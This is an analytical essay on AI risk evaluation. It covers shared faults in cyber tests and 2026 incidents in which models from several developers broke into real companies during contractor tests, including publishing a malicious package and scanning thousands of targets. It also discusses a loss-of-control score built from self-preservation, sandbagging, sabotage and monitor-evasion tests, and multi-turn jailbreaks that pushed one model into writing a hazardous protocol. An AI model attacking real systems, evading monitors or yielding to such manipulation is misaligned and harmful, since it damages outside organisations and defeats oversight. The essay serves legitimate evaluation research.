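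Models solved about 8% of UK AISI's cyber tasks only after the institute raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million. Irregular, a security company that builds cyber evaluations, found a similar effect on its private tasks when it allowed more turns. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a low limit is most likely to hide the abilities of the newest models, which evaluators most need to understand. Ten cyber tests run with the same low limit would all tend to underestimate those abilities.

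A single budget also suits some kinds of test much better than others. The Decoder reports that every model reached its best performance on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, within the standard budget. More computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A merged suite with one budget for every kind of test could therefore measure medical knowledge well but cut off the longest cyberattacks.

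Test results also depend on the harness. OpenAI notes that a model may finish a long task with a harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it with a simpler one. GPT-5.5 did better on long cyber tasks when the harness preserved the relevant context. A suite that ran all its cyber tests through a harness that didn't preserve context could understate the model's ability on every long task.

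Even the parts of a single test can share an error. Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, UK AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office network and never properly reached the industrial part, so UK AISI doesn't treat the failure as evidence that the model is bad at industrial attacks. Counting each later step as a separate failure would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

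### Four developers and one contractor

Between July and September 2026, four developers acknowledged that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during cyber tests run with Irregular. These incidents were separate from the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

Anthropic was the first to come forward, after it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked outside systems. Claude was told in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said that neither company had noticed. In four of the six runs, Claude couldn't reach its fictional target and attacked a real company whose domain had the same name. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure.

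OpenAI (2026) gave a similar explanation in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. A misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and the fictional target again shared its name with a real site. OpenAI said the model mistook the real site for part of the test and appeared to exploit a basic security flaw.

*Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, by Griffin and Metz, quotes a Meta spokesman who said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Meta's contractor, had given the model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access. The model then exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Meta learned of the incident from Irregular.

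Google emphasised its model's actions more. In The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had found public information and guessed credentials to enter three websites it thought were within the scope of the test. She said the events showed that it is important to train models to act responsibly. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* attributes the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Google told reporters it didn't consider the incidents misalignment, because Gemini had stopped when it realised the services were real.

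Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the public disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. The scenario measured whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular says its staff chose the fictional company's name without realising it matched a real domain. It adds that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

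This account doesn't fully explain Anthropic's three incidents, which the company says each involved a different fictional scenario. In one, Claude published a malicious software package to a public registry, and in another it scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company. Unintended internet access can explain those two, but a coincidental name can't. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that a shared cause doesn't make several attacks a single incident. He adds that the post gives no dates and no criteria outsiders could use to verify the improvements.

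The incidents are strong evidence that a fault in one contractor's tests can affect several developers at once. They are weaker evidence of shared errors in the test results, because incidents this rare would hardly change an average capability score and most of the harm fell on outside organisations. A similar mistake in the scoring software could have distorted all four developers' results without causing any break-ins.

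Using a different evaluator doesn't guarantee safety either. In July, UK AISI found 19 cases in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits of its cyber tests. It had deliberately given the models internet access but hadn't told them exactly how they could use it. Its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Irregular had made a different mistake, and the checks on its tests took much longer to catch it, with the earliest incidents dating from April.

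### Comparing results and correcting faults

A shared protocol also makes it easier to compare models. UK AISI gave each model a budget of 10 million tokens and found that the average number of steps completed in its corporate attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. If the budgets had differed, it would have been hard to tell how much of the increase came from the models.

UK AISI accepts a similar trade-off when it estimates time horizons. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens and uses simple control software, and acknowledges that this setup understates what models can do. Without the token limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon. Figures from these restricted tests are useful for comparing models but shouldn't serve as an upper bound on the danger.

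Evaluators can keep both benefits by running each model twice, once under shared conditions and once with the strongest setup they can build. OpenAI already asks outside evaluators to use its Codex agent as a minimum in capability tests of its models, which leaves them free to try something stronger. The second run costs more, but it can reveal dangers that the first one misses.

A shared protocol can also make faults easier to find. Suppose a fault shows up in one run out of 10,000 and four developers each do 5,000 runs. One developer would have a 39% chance of seeing it at least once, while all four together would have an 86% chance. This assumes that somebody reads the records. In Irregular's case, nobody had read them well enough until Anthropic began its review.

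The correction then spread quickly. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. One customer's review had found a problem that also affected its competitors. Four separate contractors might not have shared the fault, but fixing it at one wouldn't have helped the others.

Fixing the environment doesn't correct results from earlier tests. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that an evaluator might discover a faulty harness months later and be unable to tell a customer which runs used it. Evaluators therefore need to record the exact configuration of every run. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and switched to new testing software, it reported the change and retested models so that differences in scores wouldn't merely reflect the new setup.

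Some common standards may reduce shared faults, especially for containment. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US government agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, including checking that monitors work and verifying containment before restarting a model after an incident. Evaluators can follow such practices without using the same tasks, harness or contractor.

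### When a model recognises every team's tests

Tests from separate teams don't provide independent evidence if a model recognises them all and behaves well for that reason. Suppose a dangerous model passes any test it recognises and has a 50% chance of recognising each of three teams' tests. If the tests have unrelated giveaways, the model recognises all three only 12.5% of the time. If they all share the same giveaway, it recognises all three 50% of the time, and the second and third teams add no protection against this problem.

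The figure probably lies between these extremes, because whether a model recognizes a test depends partly on the scenario. In Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5, the model showed suspicion only when the task included an incentive to underperform. Teams that write different kinds of scenario could therefore make partly independent errors, but teams that all use the same obvious incentive probably won't.

Separately trained models can also make the opposite mistake. In Irregular's tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all treated real systems as part of a test. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its malicious package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clock showed 2026. Testing models from several developers would not have averaged out this error, because the test setup encouraged it.

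Evaluators could look for giveaways that several tests share by comparing the clues models mention when they suspect a test. If models mention the same clue in three teams' tests, such as an implausible company name or an unusually convenient password, hiring a fourth team to write similar scenarios would add little. The developer would learn more from a test without that clue, even if one of the original teams wrote it.

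## Can separate results be multiplied into one score that predicts failure?

Huang and colleagues combine the results of 29 tests into a single loss-of-control score, and models with higher scores failed more often in their simulated scenarios. Separate test results can therefore help predict how a model will behave in a longer task. The case for multiplying them is weaker, because the researchers don't report whether a sum, or capability alone, would have predicted the failures as well. Their scenarios also partly tested whether models follow harmful instructions.

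### From 29 tests to one number

The framework comes from researchers at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the University of Cambridge. It groups the five motives, three harmful capabilities and five forms of evasion listed earlier into three factors. Each of these 13 aspects has two or three tests, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more risk.

The researchers test each motive both openly and indirectly. For self-preservation, the open test gives an agent missions that would endanger its existence and records how often it refuses. For the indirect test, the researchers take dilemmas that the model has answered the same way several times, change them so that the usual answer would threaten the model's survival, and count how often it switches.

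The capability tests cover skills ranging from recalling facts to practical tasks such as repairing real software. The evasion tests measure whether a model recognises its situation, hides its abilities, misleads or persuades others, and interferes with monitoring.

The researchers average the tests within each aspect, then the aspects within each factor. This gives a score for motive (M, from five aspects), capability (C, from three) and evasion (E, from five). The loss-of-control (LoC) score is their product:

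LoC = M × C × E

The researchers multiply the three factors because they think loss of control requires all of them at once. A model that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would have an average of 0.6 but a product of zero. To predict the result of a particular scenario, they multiply the scores for the three aspects involved instead of the factor averages.

The researchers tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and five of Alibaba's Qwen models. The models averaged 0.71 on situational awareness but 0.18 on sandbagging and 0.21 on sabotage, so they often recognised monitoring but acted against it much less often. Extended reasoning raised the motive scores of three Qwen models by 18% to 33%.

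The overall loss-of-control scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. The tests measure different things, including accuracy, marks on a rubric and how often a model changes its answer, so the scores are not probabilities of losing control. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the simulated cases, well above any model's loss-of-control score. The score can at best rank models or scenarios by risk.

### How well the score predicted failures

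To validate the score, Huang and colleagues ran each model through the 20 scenarios described earlier, with 20 cases for each. GPT-4.1 served as both the monitor and a separate evaluator. The evaluator had the full record of the agent's actions, was told what to look for and could inspect the test environment. If both the monitor and the evaluator missed a harmful act, the case counted as safe, so any shared blind spots would make the models look safer than they were.

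Across the 13 models, the correlation between the LoC score and the average failure rate was 0.84. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. Across the 260 individual pairs of a model and a scenario, the correlation was 0.57.

A sample of 13 models leaves a lot of uncertainty. The usual way to estimate it is to transform the correlation r into a quantity z that roughly follows a bell curve:

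z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

For r = 0.84, z is about 1.22. Its standard error is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), or 0.32 for 13 models, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.60 to 1.84. Converting back to correlations gives an interval of about 0.54 to 0.95. The score could therefore account for 29% to 90% of the variation in failure rates among models like these.

Even this interval may be too narrow, because it treats the 13 models as independent, although five of them belong to the Qwen family. If those five gave only as much information as one model, the sample would effectively be nine models. With the same correlation, the interval would be about 0.40 to 0.97.

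The lower figure of 0.57 is partly due to noise. If a model's true failure rate in a scenario is 30%, the rate observed in 20 cases will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, so the true correlation is probably higher. Still, a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. A developer could use the score to decide which scenarios to examine first, but not to rule any out.

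Huang and colleagues also report strong correlations within some individual models, such as 0.82 across the 20 scenarios for GLM-4.7. Correlations within one model and one risk domain are much less informative, because each domain has only five scenarios. With five points, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

The researchers describe the tests behind the score as cheaper than the scenarios. Most are, because they consist of questions and answers. But the 29 tests also include 1,235 tasks in which the model operates as an agent, about three times the number of scenario cases. A developer who only wanted to know how often a model fails in these 20 scenarios might do better to run them directly. The score would be more useful if it could predict failures in scenarios that nobody has built yet. Researchers could test this by keeping the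 formula unchanged and using it to predict how future models behave in new scenarios.

### A product, a sum or capability alone

Huang and colleagues say that capability alone cannot explain the differences in risk, because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar capabilities but Gemini 3 Pro is more prone to losing control. This shows that other factors matter, but it doesn't show how much the other two factors in the score improve the prediction. They could find out by correlating the capability score alone with the same failure rates.

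Many safety tests turn out to measure general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined were closely correlated with general capabilities and the computing power used in training. Truthfulness and alignment benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, while measures of sycophancy correlated negatively. A score built from many capability-correlated benchmarks could predict failures mainly because it reflects how capable each model is.

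The validation also can't show much about whether to multiply or add. Suppose motive and evasion scores vary evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, capability scores vary evenly between 0.5 and 0.7, and the three are independent. Their product then ranges from 0.045 to 0.175, close to the range of the actual LoC scores, and its correlation with their sum is 0.98. If the real factor scores varied similarly, a sum would have predicted the failures almost as well as the product, and 13 models would be far too few to tell which was better.

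The two formulas give very different results only when one factor is close to zero. The lowest LoC score was 0.06, so no model had a factor below 0.06, and most factors must have been well above it. The theory that all three factors are necessary may be right, but the sample lacked the models that could best test it.

Research on human performance gives another reason for caution about multiplying scores. *A Meta-Analysis of the Interactive, Additive, and Relative Effects of Cognitive Ability* (2018) combined results from 40 to 55 samples, with 8,507 to 11,283 people, and found that the effects of ability and motivation add rather than multiply. Psychologists had long believed that they multiply, since a person with none of one should achieve nothing however much they have of the other. Critics of the study replied that there were good conceptual reasons to expect an interaction and that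 one of its main statistical methods was unsuitable. Van Iddekinge, Aguinis and colleagues dispute those arguments in *Assessing and Interpreting Interaction Effects* (2021).

This doesn't show that AI risks are additive too. Such studies probably include few people with no ability or no motivation at all, so they may have the same problem as the 13 models. But a convincing argument for multiplying scores isn't enough to show that multiplying fits the data better than adding.

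Security experts have had a similar debate about terrorism. Some US agencies calculated risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found it suitable to break risk into these three parts, and described risk as some function of them. Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that multiplying them could lead governments to spend money on the wrong defences. Evaluators can likewise accept the three factors in the LoC score without accepting that they should be multiplied.

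A product can mislead when the factors aren't independent, as with the three-step harm described earlier, and can even reverse a ranking. Suppose model X has a harmful motive in 40% of situations and can evade monitoring in a different 40%, while model Y has both in the same 30%. Multiplication gives 16% for X and 9% for Y, so X looks more dangerous. But X never has both at once, while Y has both in 30% of situations. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula omits such interactions, which they leave for future work.

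### How far the scenarios measured obedience

The scenarios are meant to show what happens when a model pursues a harmful goal of its own, but several of them include a suggestion or a direct instruction to carry out the harmful act. The instruction to keep a hidden copy of a dangerous program, discussed earlier, is the clearest case.

The paper's other detailed examples are less explicit but still push the model towards harm. In one, the system prompt tells the agent that controlling the training data means controlling the formation of superintelligence. In another, the agent is short of memory on a computer it shares with a competing program. Its prompt describes shutting down competitors as a common way to get resources and calls the compliance rules obsolete. In a third, a user urgently asks the agent to get access to a restricted database through another agent within 10 minutes.

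The failure rate doesn't show whether the agent acted from a misaligned motive or from obedience, because the evaluator checks only what the agent did. Motives named in the scenario descriptions, such as "curiosity" or "self-preservation", are the researchers' interpretations of the situations they designed.

Obedience to harmful requests could also explain part of the 0.84 correlation. Some of the evasion tests ask the model to help disguise harmful content or to complete a risky task while avoiding a monitor. A model that refuses harmful requests scores low on those tests and also fails less often in the scenarios. If this is the main reason the score works, a much simpler measure, how often a model refuses, might predict failures nearly as well.

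Obedience can be the whole explanation only if it also affects tests that contain no harmful request, such as whether a model prefers AI-written text. Obedience is also a safety problem, because a malicious user can do great damage with an agent that follows any instruction. But that is closer to misuse than to a model escaping human control, and the solutions are different. The score would be much better evidence about the models' own tendencies if it also predicted failures in the same scenarios with neutral instructions.

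### What one number can hide

Models with the same score can need very different safeguards. The table shows three invented models:

| Model | Motive | Capability | Evasion | Product | Average | Highest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

Models A and B have the same product, but A is very capable and rarely shows a harmful motive, so its developer should worry about theft and misuse. If a malicious user supplied the motive, that factor would be 1 and the product would be 0.40 for A and only 0.16 for B. Model B is less capable and shows harmful motives more often, so its developer should first try to reduce them.

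Model C ranks as the safest of the three by the product but the most dangerous by the average. The product is the better guide if C's motive score is accurate, since a model without harmful motives has little reason to misuse its abilities. But if C recognised the motive tests and its real score was 0.5, the product should have been 0.45, ten times as high. A very low motive score can therefore cancel out strong evidence of danger from the other tests, even though motive is probably the hardest factor to measure. All ten motive tests use only questions or conversations, so none shows what the model does when it can operate tools.

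Huang and colleagues recognise that one score can hide different combinations. They found that Qwen3-14B and MiniMax-M2.5 had similar LoC scores for different reasons, and they recommend also looking at the separate factors and aspects. Jin and colleagues do this too, by publishing a profile instead of a total.

Engineers have had the same problem with a method that multiplies ratings for how severe a fault is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. In an example from Quality Digest, a publication on quality management, a dangerous fault that affects one vehicle in three but might be caught before production gets the same number as an equally common cosmetic fault that can't be caught at the design stage. With a simplified scale of four ratings (1, 3, 6 and 9), the 64 possible combinations produce 16 different numbers.

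Averaging within each factor hides further differences. Suppose one model scores 0.4 on all five evasion aspects, while another scores 1.0 on sabotage and 0.25 on the other four. Both have an evasion score of 0.4, but the second always succeeds when it tries to sabotage the monitor. This difference would show up in the researchers' scores for scenarios that involve sabotage, but not in the overall LoC score.

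Averaging also gives equal weight to components that may matter much less than the others. If a model's situational awareness rose from 0.71 to 1.0 and nothing else changed, its evasion score would rise by 0.058. For a model that started with an evasion score of 0.4, this would raise the LoC score by about 15%, although the model was no more likely to hide or interfere. The difference between awareness and willingness to act matters in practice, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was highly aware of its situation but much less willing than Gemini 3 Pro to act against monitoring.

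The product also depends on where each scale starts. If the capability score came only from multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guessed would score about 0.25. Correcting for guessing would lower A's capability score from 0.8 to 0.73 and B's from 0.4 to 0.2. Their products would be 0.073 and 0.04 instead of equal. Evaluators therefore need to decide what zero means on every test before they multiply the results.

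### Weights and compensation

Researchers who study countries and institutions have debated these choices for decades. They call a number like the LoC score a composite indicator. The best known is probably the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy.

Much of the debate is about compensation, which means letting a good result in one area make up for a bad result in another. An ordinary average allows full compensation. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) notes that a country with uneven results can therefore score as well as one with even results. *Monitoring multidimensional phenomena with a multicriteria composite performance interval approach* (2021) describes penalising imbalance by using either the geometric mean (for three scores, the cube root of their product) or only the lowest score.

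These methods are strict when high scores are good, because one very bad result pulls down the total. In the LoC score, high numbers are bad, so multiplication lets one reassuring result pull down the whole risk score. This is right if the factor is necessary for harm and evaluators have measured it well. But the cybersecurity incidents in 2026 show that models can attack real companies because they wrongly believe they are in a simulation, without any of the five motives in the framework. A developer who wanted a cautious rule could look at the highest factor as well as the product.

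Any composite score includes a judgement about how much each part should count, even when all parts count equally. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that equal weights may hide a lack of evidence for any particular weights. If two tests measure nearly the same thing, the score can count it twice. In the LoC score, the weights depend partly on how many tests and aspects the researchers put in each group. One software-engineering benchmark makes up a sixth of the capability factor because it is one of two tests for one of three aspects.

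The weights don't determine how much each part influences the ranking. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a dean who averages three measures of her staff's work: publications, teaching and administration. If the variance of publications is seven times that of each of the other two, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total, and teaching and administration account for about 1.6% each, calculated the same way.

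Giving the three measures the same variance doesn't fully solve the problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each is almost three times as influential as publications. Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices, including two university rankings, and found that the stated weights hardly ever matched the actual influence. In most cases, different weights alone couldn't have fixed this because the measures were too closely related.

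The LoC score probably has a similar imbalance. Models differed most in monitoring evasion, so this factor probably has a large influence on their ranking. Their scores for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats only ranged from 0.58 to 0.74, so these scores did little to separate them. But if every model has dangerous knowledge of weapons, that could be the most important result for a decision about release, and a ranking wouldn't show it.

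The OECD recommends testing how much an index changes when its developers make different reasonable choices, such as leaving out one measure or combining the results in another way. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, does part of this by calculating both an ordinary average and a geometric mean. If the two give very different rankings, some organisations owe their position to strong results that make up for a weak one. Huang and colleagues could publish the same comparison for their 13 models to show which rankings depend on multiplying the results.

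The index also replaces zeros with one billionth, because a single zero would make the whole product zero. This keeps the calculation possible but hardly softens the penalty, because an organisation with two perfect scores and one zero would still get only 0.001. Zeros would be a bigger problem in a risk score. A model that showed no harmful motive in 400 independent questions could still show one in up to about 0.75% of similar cases, at 95% confidence, but the formula would put its risk at zero.

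### Training against the score

Developers can use the separate results to decide what to fix. Huang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.5-27B, which had scored above 0.3 on self-preservation, pro-AI bias and sycophancy. They trained versions of the model on about 1,000 safe examples for each motive they wanted to reduce, and kept these examples separate from the 400 scenario cases. Versions trained on fewer motives went through their examples more times, so all versions received a similar amount of training.

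| Motives targeted in training | Average failure rate | Average on five general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 86.24 |
| The one with the highest score | 28% | 85.18 |
| The three that scored above 0.3 | 25% | 85.73 |
| All five | 25% | 83.49 |

Training on the three motives where the model was weak reduced failures as much as training on all five, and the model lost less of its general ability. This is good evidence for diagnosing models with separate tests. It doesn't depend on multiplying the results, because the researchers chose the three motives using each motive's own score.

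They also told the monitor which kinds of evasion the original model was best at. This alone reduced the average failure rate from 32% to 30%. Combined with the training on three motives, it reduced the rate to 22%. Without that training, the information helped most in scenarios about competition between AI systems, where failures fell from 48% to 37%. Failures also fell from 22% to 17% in scenarios where AI systems cooperate to get round restrictions. These two improvements alone should have reduced the average by about 4 percentage points, so failures must have become more common in at least one of the other two domains. Warning a monitor about some kinds of evasion may make it more likely to miss others.

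The researchers don't report the LoC score of the retrained models, so it is unclear whether the score still predicts failures after a developer has trained a model to improve on it. The training examples came from the same framework as the tests, so the motive scores may have fallen more than the actual risk. Failures fell by about a fifth. If the motive score had fallen by half, the LoC score would also have halved, exaggerating the improvement.

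This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it. A score that predicts failures well in other models may predict them badly in models trained to improve that score.

Multiplication rewards developers most for reducing the factor that is already lowest. For Model A in the earlier table, reducing the motive score by 0.1 would halve the LoC score. The same reduction in evasion would cut it by 20%, and in capability by only 12.5%. The OECD notes that geometric indices encourage countries to work on their weakest areas, but in a risk score the lowest factor is often less urgent to reduce. Developers also have commercial reasons not to reduce capability, so they would probably concentrate on motive. Real improvements in motive would be valuable, but a model could also learn to give better answers to questions about its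 motives without behaving differently.

Some tests could reward training that makes a model less safe. One of the two curiosity tests gives the model ambiguous requests and counts how often it asks for clarification. The framework treats more questions as more risk, although asking is often the safest thing an agent can do. If a developer trained a model to ask in 10% of these cases instead of 50%, its motive score would fall by 0.04. If the motive score started at 0.4, the LoC score would fall by 10%, even though the model would be more likely to act on a misunderstanding.

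Developers could guard against this by keeping some tests and scenarios out of training and running them before and after each change. If the LoC score fell much more than the failure rate in those scenarios, they would know that the model had mostly learned the tests.

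## Is a profile of separate results more informative than one score?

A profile contains at least as much information as any score computed from it, because a reader can calculate the score from the profile but cannot recover the separate results from the score. The extra information is useful only if it could change a decision and the separate results are accurate enough to rely on.

An ordinary average can hide a serious weakness. *DeepSight* (2026) presents a safety-testing toolkit and averages the results of nine tests for each of 14 models. Kimi-K2-Thinking has the best average, at 74.9%, but ties for the worst result on manipulation, with a safety rate of 1.1%. GPT-4o comes second overall, at 73.6%, and does best on manipulation, at 33.3%. Counting the manipulation test twice would put GPT-4o first and Kimi third.

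Jin and colleagues publish a profile of each of their twelve models and no overall score.

### Knowledge, defence and severity

Jin and colleagues consider an attack in which someone finds out what a model knows, wears down its defences and then uses what it writes. They measure each stage separately, in biology and chemistry.

To measure knowledge, they gave every model 3,773 multiple-choice questions with four options each. They then used item response theory to place the models and the questions on one scale. A model has an even chance of knowing the answer to a question at its own level, and a better chance with easier questions. If it doesn't know the answer, it guesses:

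P(correct) = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − b)</sup>)

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both measured in logits, and 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time. A model one logit higher does so about 80% of the time, and a model one logit lower about 45%. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds that the model answers correctly without guessing by about 2.7.

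The researchers estimated each question's difficulty from how many models answered it correctly. They found the ability that best explained each model's pattern of right and wrong answers. Since every model answered every question, ranking the models by ability gave nearly the same order in each subject as ranking them by percentage correct. The main benefit of the method here is that it gives a standard error for each ability estimate. These standard errors ranged from 0.09 to 0.16 logits. However, an empty reply counts as a wrong answer, so a filter that blocks replies could make a model look less knowledgeable than it is.

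Most of the questions cover ordinary science that an untrained attacker would need, and only 304 concern specific hazards. On those 304, DeepSeek V4-Pro overtakes GPT-5.5, but the gap of 1.3 percentage points is too small to mean much.

The defence test has 298 scenarios, each with five rounds of conversation. The attacking system continues after a refusal to test whether the model keeps refusing. In one scenario, it posed as a fire department's emergency team. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused the first request in 20 characters, but by the fifth round it had written a complete technical protocol.

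An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scores each conversation out of 100, with up to 25 points each for recognising the manipulation, containing leaks, staying coherent and holding firm across the rounds. Eight of the twelve models scored lowest on containing leaks, so models often gave away technical details even when they noticed the manipulation.

For the last stage, the researchers asked 200 separate open-ended questions and recorded how often the model withheld an answer, either by refusing or by returning nothing. The same judge scored the answers it did give out of 100 for how complete they were, how easy they would be to carry out, how accessible the materials were and how far the content went beyond public sources. The average is called conditional severity because it covers only the questions the model answered. Jin and colleagues always report it with the share of answers withheld, since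 severity alone doesn't distinguish a model that almost never answers from one that almost always does.

### Why the results can't simply be added

The profile contains an ability in logits, two scores out of 100 and a proportion. More knowledge means more danger, while a higher defence score means less.

Suppose someone measured danger as knowledge minus defence. GPT-5.5 has an average knowledge score of 1.40 and a defence score of 96.3, which gives −94.9. DeepSeek V3 has 0.13 and 60.2, which gives about −60.1, so it looks more dangerous. If defence ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, GPT-5.5 would score 0.44 and DeepSeek V3 about −0.47, so the ranking would reverse even though neither model had changed.

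Jin and colleagues are right that a plain sum of the results would be meaningless. Evaluators could solve the problem of units by converting every result to a common scale, but they would have to decide how many points of defence equal one logit of knowledge, and the tests provide no evidence about that. The meaning of the converted sum would therefore depend mostly on its designers' choices.

### What the profile showed

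The table gives results for seven of the twelve models. "Empty turns" is the share of defence-conversation turns in which the service returned nothing.

| Model | Knowledge, biology | Knowledge, chemistry | Defence | Answers withheld | Severity when it answers | Empty turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +1.59 | +1.21 | 96.3 | 12.0% | 72.8 | 28.0% |
| Kimi K3 | +1.04 | +0.83 | 95.8 | 4.5% | 70.9 | 2.3% |
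| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.37 | +1.11 | 99.6 | 18.0% | 78.0 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.29 | +0.56 | 89.9 | 14.0% | 73.9 | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +0.82 | +0.45 | 73.3 | 10.5% | 77.1 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.24 | +0.02 | 60.2 | 1.0% | 74.3 | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −2.05 | −4.09 | 65.3 | 0.0% | 69.6 | 0.0% |

Defence varied most, from 60.2 for DeepSeek V3 to 99.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.8. Severity varied much less, between 69.3 and 78.0. Claude Opus 4.8 tied for the best defence score but had the highest severity, so a model that resists attackers well doesn't necessarily give them less when it does answer.

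The stages also changed differently over time. From the earliest to the latest release, the GPT models' defence rose from 65.3 to 96.3, while the DeepSeek models' rose only from 60.2 to 73.3. In all three families with several releases, knowledge generally increased and severity ended higher than it began. A single score could have shown a family as improving even as its models became more knowledgeable and wrote more usable answers.

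Across the twelve models, the rank correlations between the stages were 0.56 for knowledge and defence, 0.47 for knowledge and severity, and 0.33 for defence and severity. These values are far enough below 1 to suggest that one result can't stand in for the others, but twelve models are too few to establish this. The 95% interval for knowledge and defence runs from 0.02 to 0.88, so the true correlation could be almost zero or very strong. None of the three correlations is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

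Comparing individual models provides clearer evidence. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are fairly close in knowledge but 22.5 points apart in defence, and very few of their replies were empty. A knowledge test alone would have missed the difference in defence.

Even one entry in the profile can hide a weakness. Claude Opus 4 scored 97.0 for defence in biology but 82.0 in chemistry, although its knowledge of chemistry is greater. In a smaller cybersecurity trial, GPT-4o averaged 61.2 for defence, but it scored 100 on some kinds of attack and 35 on others. Evaluators therefore need to decide how finely to divide each entry as well as whether to combine the entries.

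### When the service returns nothing

The silent filtering mentioned earlier most affected three Claude models, which returned nothing in 67.8% to 78.6% of turns. Jin and colleagues count an empty reply as a successful defence. This is reasonable for measuring what a user can get from the service, but it gives little information about the model itself.

Claude Opus 4's defence score is 89.9 overall but only 69.4 in the 76 scenarios where every turn produced a visible reply. Its overall score would be 27.1 if the scenarios in which it never replied counted as complete failures. Opus 4.5 and 4.8 still scored above 98 when every reply was visible, but that happened in only 37 and 57 of the 298 scenarios, respectively. The filter may have blocked the hardest requests, which would make the remaining scenarios unusually easy.

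This weakens one of the comparisons in the study. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek V3 have almost the same average knowledge and differ by 29.7 points in defence, but the gap is only about 9 points if Opus 4's score includes only scenarios without empty replies. The filter could also explain part of the gap between Opus 4's biology and chemistry scores, if it blocks biology more often.

A developer can change or remove a filter without retraining the model, and may offer the same model to some customers without the filter. A buyer therefore needs to know how much of the protection comes from the filter and how much from the model itself.

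### Two models with the same expected harm

There is one natural way to combine two of the entries. If w is the share of answers a model withholds and s is the average severity of the rest, the expected harm per question is:

(1 − w) × s

Suppose one model withholds 95% of its answers and the rest have a severity of 80, while another withholds 20% and the rest have a severity of 5. Both have an expected harm of 4, since 0.05 × 80 = 4 and 0.80 × 5 = 4.

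Over 100 questions, the first model gives about five highly usable answers and the second gives 80 nearly useless ones. A persistent attacker would much prefer the first. If each question had an independent 5% chance of getting a highly usable answer from it, an attacker who asked 45 questions would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one. If all the second model's answers were as useless as its average one, asking it more questions would never produce a highly usable answer.

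The developers would also need to fix different problems. The first developer should look for the harmful requests that its model still answers and make those answers less useful. The second may have little reason to make its model refuse more often, since that could block harmless questions for almost no gain in safety.

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, because that single number treats a rare disaster as equivalent to a frequent minor accident. They preferred to define it as "probability and consequence". They described risk fully by listing what could happen, how likely each outcome was and how much damage it would do. They could then draw a curve showing the probability of at least a given amount of damage.

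By that standard, the profile's two numbers still leave out a lot of detail. An average severity of 76 could mean that every answer scored 76, or that half scored 52 and half scored 100. A curve would show how often a model produces an answer in the most dangerous range, which may be what a regulator most needs to know.

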